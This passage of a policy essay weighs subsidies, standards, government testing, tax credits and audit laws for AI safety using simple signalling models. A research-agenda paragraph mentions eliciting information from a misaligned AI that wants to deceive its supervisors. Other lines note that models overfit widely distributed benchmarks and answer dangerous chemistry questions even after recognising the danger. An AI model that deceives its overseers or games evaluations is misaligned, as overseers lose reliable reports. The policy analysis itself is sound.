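Standards on both companies can make both better off. If the provider must raise safety to 0.5 and the specialist must raise it to 1, each adds 0.5 and earns 0.25, more than it earned without regulation, and the product is twice as safe. Both companies would have agreed to this without regulation if the agreement could be enforced, as the standards now ensure, but each would have gained by doing less once the other had done its share, so neither could trust the other. A standard of 0.5 for the provider alone would raise safety to 0.75 but cut the provider's earnings to about 0.13.

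Whether such a standard backfires depends on how the provider is paid. In Tsoy's model, where firms pay the provider more for a safer system, auditing the firms' total safety doesn't cause the provider to cut back. The provider here instead gets a fixed share of revenue and isn't paid for the specialist's savings. A regulator should therefore look at the contracts between providers and their customers before setting a standard for the customers alone.

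Backfiring also requires customers who pay for safety. If they don't, neither company does any safety work without regulation, so a weak standard can't make the product less safe. Evidence that customers pay for safety is scarce, so this risk may be smaller than the paper's title suggests.

### What a mandate does to a signal

When every developer has to do the same safety work, only work beyond that minimum can show which ones are strong. If the law requires one unit from each developer in the spending model, the strong one does four units instead of three, even though three was already well above the minimum. The same increase occurred when the government paid for everyone's first unit.

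The law therefore produces two extra units, one from each developer, at a total cost of 3. Before counting the cost of enforcement, welfare rises if a unit prevents harm worth more than 1.5. The threshold was 1.6 for a fixed payment and 1.3 for a refund. But the law also gets safety work from the weak developer, where a unit may prevent more harm.

To set itself apart from weak developers, the strong developer must be able to show safety investment above the minimum. If receivers ignore anything beyond 3.5 units, it can't show its fourth unit, and one in five weak developers will imitate it by investing 3.5. A compulsory pass-fail certificate doesn't show any investment above the minimum, so strong developers would have to find another signal, such as a harder test.

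A very demanding standard is an exception. If the law required five units, a weak developer would have to spend 10, the most receivers will pay for any developer, so it would have no reason to stay in the market. Receivers could then infer that every remaining developer was strong. The standard would give them the same information as a voluntary signal, but only by removing the weak developers.

Exceeding a minimum standard isn't always evidence of strength either. In simulations by Laufer and colleagues, companies exceed it when safety work also makes it cheaper to improve performance. Receivers should be cautious about inferring strength from extra safety work that any developer would find profitable.

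A law can require developers to publish test results as well as run the tests. If every certificate listed the faults that the laboratory found before repairs, receivers could tell strong developers from weak ones even though all had passed. Compulsory publication would also prevent developers from hiding failures. A government can therefore have every developer tested without losing information about which ones are strong, provided that receivers can understand the results.

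### The instruments side by side

The table assumes honest testing and effective enforcement.

| Instrument | Safety work | What receivers learn | Public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed payment per unit | Increases, but part of the payment replaces private spending | No change until receivers ignore further work | Costs more than a refund for the same extra work |
| Refund of part of the cost | Increases without displacement if weak developers can claim all their extra costs | No change at first, but imitation begins at a lower rate of support | Costs less than a fixed payment while the signal holds |
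| Subsidy for a certificate | Strong developers certify, and weak ones join if the subsidy is large | Most when only the strong certify, nothing when everyone does | Grows with the subsidy and the number certified |
| Tax on uncertified developers with a small subsidy | Same as an equal total subsidy while weak developers stay | Same as an equal total subsidy while weak developers stay | Raises revenue when only the strong certify |
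| Liability for harm | Increases if developers can pay and don't underestimate the harm, but may discourage investigation | Strong developers can still distinguish themselves by doing more | Mainly the cost of courts |
| Minimum standard for developers | Weak developers rise to the minimum, and strong ones may go further | Nothing from compliance unless weak developers leave, but extra work can be informative | Mainly the cost of enforcement |
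| Minimum standard for downstream firms only | Can fall if the standard is weak | Nothing from bare compliance | Mainly the cost of enforcement |
| Limited release followed by approval | Fewer people face an untested system | How harmful the system is, but not which developers are strong | Mainly the cost of the regulator's staff |

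## Apply the checks to existing programmes and proposals

The models suggest five questions about any programme. Who gets the money or the service, and for what? Who sees the result? Could a weak developer take part as cheaply as a strong one? What would developers have done anyway? How will their rivals respond?

This section covers free testing by the US government, a British research fund, an American proposal for tax credits and procurement preferences, and an Illinois audit law. Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of how any of them changed developers' safety work, so most claims about their effects are predictions.

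### Free testing by the US government

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for national security risks. Developers receive free testing rather than cash. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in August 2024, which CAISI has since renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities (MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* gives the dates). By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

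Since all five of these developers take part, participation can't show which of them is safest. It may not distinguish them from weaker developers either. In the certificate example, a weak developer had to pay 12 because it couldn't get the certificate without repairing its faults. But CAISI's agreements only support "voluntary product improvements", so a weak developer could hand over a model, receive a list of faults and repair none of them.

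Published results would make participation more informative, but a June 2026 article relayed a report that the US administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Later that month, US Senator Budd wrote to two White House officials about it (Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*).

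The White House then finished a separate voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, under an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June. The order asks developers for access to their models up to 30 days before release. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported in August that the tests were ready and described them as measuring models' hacking capabilities. The official she quoted did not say which metrics the government would use or how it would report results. The framework is confidential, and according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the developers have to publish results or say who took part.

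More than 25 organisations asked the White House to publish its AI framework. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accept that some parts may have to stay secret but ask for the standards, requirements and structure. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the framework, the names of the participants and the legal authority for the reviews (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit in September.

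The White House has a point about some of the material. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*, it says national security tests may contain classified information, and a detailed account of how a model broke into a system could help an attacker. A list of participants seems less likely to do so.

That list changes what receivers can infer when a developer publishes nothing. Suppose a test reliably tells strong developers from weak ones, developers may publish their own results, and every strong developer that takes the test does so. If receivers know that every developer took the test, they infer that one that publishes nothing is weak and value it at 4. If they know only that half of developers took it, a third of those that publish nothing are strong, so receivers value each of them at 6. Secrecy about who took part therefore raises the value receivers place on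 a weak developer by 2.

Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review, and he called the process "productive". Receivers learned from this that OpenAI took part, but not how the model performed.

Participation may also depend on a developer's size. The White House previewed the framework with selected technology companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), citing Semafor, reports that smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out. If customers treat a government review as an endorsement, a careful start-up without an invitation cannot earn one. An audit that only rich developers can afford has the same problem, because receivers learn from it which developers are rich.

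The government sees the results, so the tests can still work as a signal to one receiver. Officials might ask a developer to delay a dangerous model, or they might choose a different supplier. But if only the government knows the standard, outsiders can't check whether such a decision was about safety.

The stronger case for the programme is that it finds faults. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards, and CAISI can test them in classified settings. Developers already run many tests of their own, but they probably can't reproduce tests that rely on classified knowledge, so these tests should displace less of the developers' own testing than ordinary ones would.

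CAISI is also cheap. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* in November 2026. With a cost of public funds of 0.3, its work has to be worth $13 million a year plus the cost of the developers' staff time. Preventing one serious cyberattack could easily justify that. But there is no public count of the faults CAISI has found or of how many of them developers have fixed. CAISI could publish those totals without naming a developer or describing an attack, and they would show more clearly than the number of evaluations whether the programme works.

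The centre's independence is less secure than the certificate model assumes. According to AP, officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, and the centre has no permanent head. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry. Others think a closer connection to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Both could be true, but a developer's clean result is weaker evidence if politicians could have changed it.

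The centre still produces some public work. Under its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, it helped write ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing, which ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* summarises. It also worked with the company Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 models. A typical model answered about half the questions correctly, and the best about 67%. Even when a model recognised a question as potentially dangerous, it usually answered. Customers could easily misread these scores, because a higher-scoring model may be more dangerous.

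The White House has also complicated getting a second opinion from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, citing Politico, says the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them. AISI had no access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, though it did test Astra before release.

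### Research grants from the UK's Alignment Project

AISI's Alignment Project funds outside research into making AI systems behave as people intend. It doesn't pay developers for their own safety spending, so a grant doesn't directly make either weak or strong developers look better. Developers benefit when they use the results, and if researchers publish them, weak developers can use them as easily as strong ones.

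That can be an advantage. In the spending model, a unit of visible safety work costs the strong developer 1 and the weak one 2. If a publicly funded discovery halves both costs, the strong developer has to do six units instead of three to deter imitation, as it did with a 50% refund. But the real cost of each unit has also halved, so the six units still cost 3. If each unit prevents harm worth about 1.67, as before, the three extra units are worth 5 to outsiders for each strong developer that uses the discovery. With ten such developers, the government could spend up to about 38 on the research before its cost, including the cost of raising the money, exceeded the gain.

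But strong developers won't welcome every discovery. If the research mainly taught weak developers what strong ones already knew, a unit might still cost the strong developer 1 while the weak developer's cost fell to 1.2. The strong developer would need five units to distinguish itself and would pay for all of them. Total welfare would rise by about 1.3 for each strong developer, before subtracting the cost of the research, but the strong developer would be 2 worse off. The government shouldn't count on strong developers to share their methods with such a project voluntarily.

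UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, one part of the project's research agenda, gives examples of the work the project is looking for. One question is how to get a misaligned AI system to reveal more information when its supervisors know that it wants to deceive them. Another comes from research on contracts. Simple contracts that pay in proportion to output can be the best choice when an employer doesn't know everything an employee might do, but the proof assumes that the employee can't do severe damage. The open question is what arrangement would be best for an AI system that could do such damage.

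Research on these problems uses much of the same theory as safety signalling, but the AI system is the sender. Most of the work is also far from being used in a product. A developer would probably pay for less of it than for, say, better resistance to misuse, so there is less private spending for a grant to displace. If a developer's own staff applied, the funder would have to ask whether the developer had already planned the work.

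Another argument for this kind of grant, from Fox (2025) in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, is that even if a large, concerted effort to solve alignment failed, governments would learn something important about the danger. Fox estimated that worldwide spending on alignment was below $400 million a year, about 0.3% of what venture capitalists invested in AI start-ups in 2024. He also estimated that eleven countries could raise it almost tenfold by adding 1% of their research budgets. He calls the spending figure a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it dates from March 2025, so it is more reliable as evidence that spending was small then than as an estimate of spending now.

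By contrast, Nvidia's pledge of October 2026 is private support in kind. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* reports that Nvidia promised British researchers five years of computing capacity through cloud companies it had not yet named.

### Tax credits and procurement preferences

The most detailed proposal to subsidise developers themselves is *Racing to Safety*, by law professors Eyal-Cohen and Arbel. They argue that AI companies invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. They expect a tax credit to meet less resistance than regulation because it can make safety research profitable without restricting capability research. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes several other rewards.

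| Measure | Proposed terms | Precedent or model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research credit | A tax credit for what developers spend on safety research | The US tax credit for research on rare diseases |
| Safety usage credit | A tax reduction, for example 10% per token, for customers of certified systems | Credits for energy-efficient products |
| AI Safety Charter | Priority in government purchasing, faster security clearances, simpler compliance and access to government data | The government's purchases of COVID-19 vaccines |
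| Licensing of safety patents | Inventors must license their methods to rivals at modest royalties | Fair and non-discriminatory patent licensing |
| Public recognition | A presidential medal for perhaps three organisations a year, and a safety leaderboard | The Baldrige award for quality |

Arbel argues that a subsidy can change how leading developers spend their money even if they don't need it. The drug companies that received the rare-disease credit were also rich, he says, and the credit changed what they spent their next dollar on. He makes the same point about OpenAI, whose safety team, by his account, got 1–2% of the computing power instead of the promised 20%.

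This reply is partly right, because a credit makes the next unit of safety work cheaper even for a rich company, which a fixed grant may not do. But the drug precedent is weaker evidence than it seems. The law that created the credit also gave makers of rare-disease drugs seven years of exclusive sales, so we can't tell from the hundreds of approvals in the following decades how much the credit contributed.

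Drugs also have a clear end point, regulatory approval, but safety research has none, even according to the proposal itself. The tax scholar Doron Narotzki explains in a review of the 2025 draft that the proposal would start with broad categories of spending that officials can verify, such as staff training and work on interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its answers), and refine them later. Tax officials may lack the expertise to judge the claims, and companies could lobby for weaker standards or move abroad to avoid penalties.

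Arbel regards the difficulty of telling safety research from capability research as the most serious objection. He answers that developers already have every reason to invest in capability, so they would gain little from an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy, and would risk their reputations. But a developer needs no scheme to claim the credit for work it already does and pass the money to shareholders. Broad categories of eligible work make this easier, so a credit only for spending above a developer's previous level would be safer.

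Recovering tax benefits from developers whose systems later prove unsafe would help preserve the signal more than any other part of the proposal. In the certificate example, where certification costs 8 for the strong developer and 12 for the weak one, the subsidy must be between 5 and 6 for the only stable outcome to be that the strong developer certifies and the weak one does not. If developers have to repay the subsidy after a serious failure, and the chance of one is 10% for the strong developer and 50% for the weak one, a subsidy of 8 is worth an average of 7.2 to the strong developer but only 4 to the weak one. The range that works then widens to between about 5.6 and 12, so officials can misjudge the costs quite badly and still preserve the signal.

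Repayment depends on the government detecting failures, tracing them to the right system and finding enough money left in the company to recover. *Catalytic Regulation* leaves repayment out of its description of the credit and concentrates on rewards. That may make the package easier to pass, but it also removes the feature that makes the subsidy worth less to weak developers.

The usage credit has a different problem, because it grows with sales. Suppose certification costs a large weak developer $200 million a year in testing and repairs, and a small strong one $20 million. If the large developer sells $5 billion of AI services, a 10% credit gives its customers $500 million. The developer will certify if it can capture half of that through higher prices. The small developer has sales of $100 million, so it could capture at most $10 million and may not certify. Only the weaker product would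 then carry the certificate. The government would also give up $500 million in revenue, mostly on sales that would have happened anyway, and this would cost the economy a further $150 million.

A procurement preference looks better in the model. Suppose government contracts are worth an extra 2 to a developer that officials recognise as strong. Recognition is then worth 8 instead of 6, so the strong developer does four units of visible safety work instead of three. If the government pays no more for its AI than before, the fourth unit raises welfare as long as it prevents harm worth more than its cost of 1. With a refund, the harm prevented had to exceed 1.3. If officials instead pay the strong developer 2 above the usual price, the threshold rises from 1 to 1.6, the same as for a fixed payment per unit.

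Officials also have to recognise the strong developer and award contracts for safety alone. Arbel cites Anthropic's recent dispute with the Department of War as evidence that federal purchasing matters even to leading AI companies. If purchasing decisions also depend on such disputes, developers will have less reason to compete on safety.

Compulsory licensing could solve the copying problem without public money, if the government could enforce it. The safety method in the earlier example cost 60 and was worth 25 to each of four developers. If the other three each paid the inventor a royalty of 12, the inventor would get 61 in total, including its own benefit of 25, and would go ahead. Welfare would rise by 40, compared with 29.5 when the government paid for the method. But enforcing the royalty requires knowing who uses the method, and a rival could apply a new training technique in its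 own data centres without outsiders noticing.

Arbel thinks that prestige, unlike a tax credit, is hard to fake. His evidence for its effects is encouraging but weak. He cites an analysis that put the benefits of the Baldrige award at about 820 times its costs, but NIST, which runs the award, commissioned the analysis. He also cites a US workplace-safety programme whose members have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. Safe workplaces are the most likely to join, so their lower injury rates may show that membership is a good signal of safety without showing that it makes workplaces safer.

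Leaderboards can also mislead. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that models learn to do well on widely distributed tests, which is why his company keeps DualChem's data private. A safety leaderboard would also need private test data, as well as an independent operator.

Arbel claims more broadly that these measures have little downside because they are cheap and rule nothing out. In the certificate example, however, a subsidy that was only 2 too high turned a welfare gain into a loss because it brought in weak developers. A modest research credit carries less of this risk than a generous credit for certified products. The whole package is still a proposal, so there are no results to test these predictions against.

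### Mandatory audits in Illinois

Illinois SB 315 requires annual audits of large AI developers from 2028. It pays developers nothing, but it changes what receivers can infer from a voluntary audit, and therefore what a government gains by subsidising one.

Suppose an audit and the repairs it leads to cost a strong developer 3 and a weak one 6.5. Receivers value a developer at 10 if they think it is strong and at 4 if they think it is weak. Passing for strong would gain the weak developer 6, which is less than its costs, so without a law only the strong developer buys the audit, and it is left with 7. If a law requires both to be audited and receivers see only that both passed, they value each at 7. That leaves the strong developer with 4 and the weak one with 0.5. A strong developer that has always favoured audits may therefore dislike a law that requires everyone to have one.

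As with universal certification, outsiders may still be better off because the weak developer repairs its faults. Here the repairs are worthwhile if the harm they prevent exceeds 6.5 plus the value of knowing which developer is weak.

Publishing the faults that auditors found would restore the signal, but the weak developer would then be worth 4 and owe 6.5, so it might leave the market.

The law can weaken the signal even before 2028. Suppose receivers will keep trusting developers that were audited in 2027, when audits were still voluntary. For a weak developer that expects to make the repairs in 2028 anyway, making them a year early costs about 0.6 at an interest rate of 10%, far less than the 6 it could gain by being mistaken for a strong one. Every developer would therefore be audited in 2027, and receivers would learn nothing from the audits. Outsiders would benefit from the repairs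 a year sooner, without a subsidy.

Developers may doubt that the audits will start. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for limits on state regulation of AI, as Arbel notes. If weak developers think the law has an even chance of surviving, an early audit costs them about 3.5 each on average, and about 70% of them imitate strong developers. The signal is still informative, but much less than it would be without the law.

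After 2028, a subsidy for the required audit would mostly pay for work that large developers have to do anyway. Paying 2 towards each audit would cost the economy 0.6 per developer and add no audits unless it kept a developer in the market. A government would do better to pay for tests harder than the law requires, or for help in reading the reports. It could also subsidise audits for smaller developers that the law doesn't cover. These developers could still use a voluntary audit to show that they are careful, and they are the most likely to be short of cash.

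Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted independent evaluators, but AP points out that the companies can limit those evaluators' access or stop using them. The law may improve on this voluntary evaluation in one respect, because a developer can't simply drop a required audit. But LawAI's objection would apply here too if developers chose and paid their own auditors, because a lenient auditor would let a weak developer skip some of the repairs that give the law its value.
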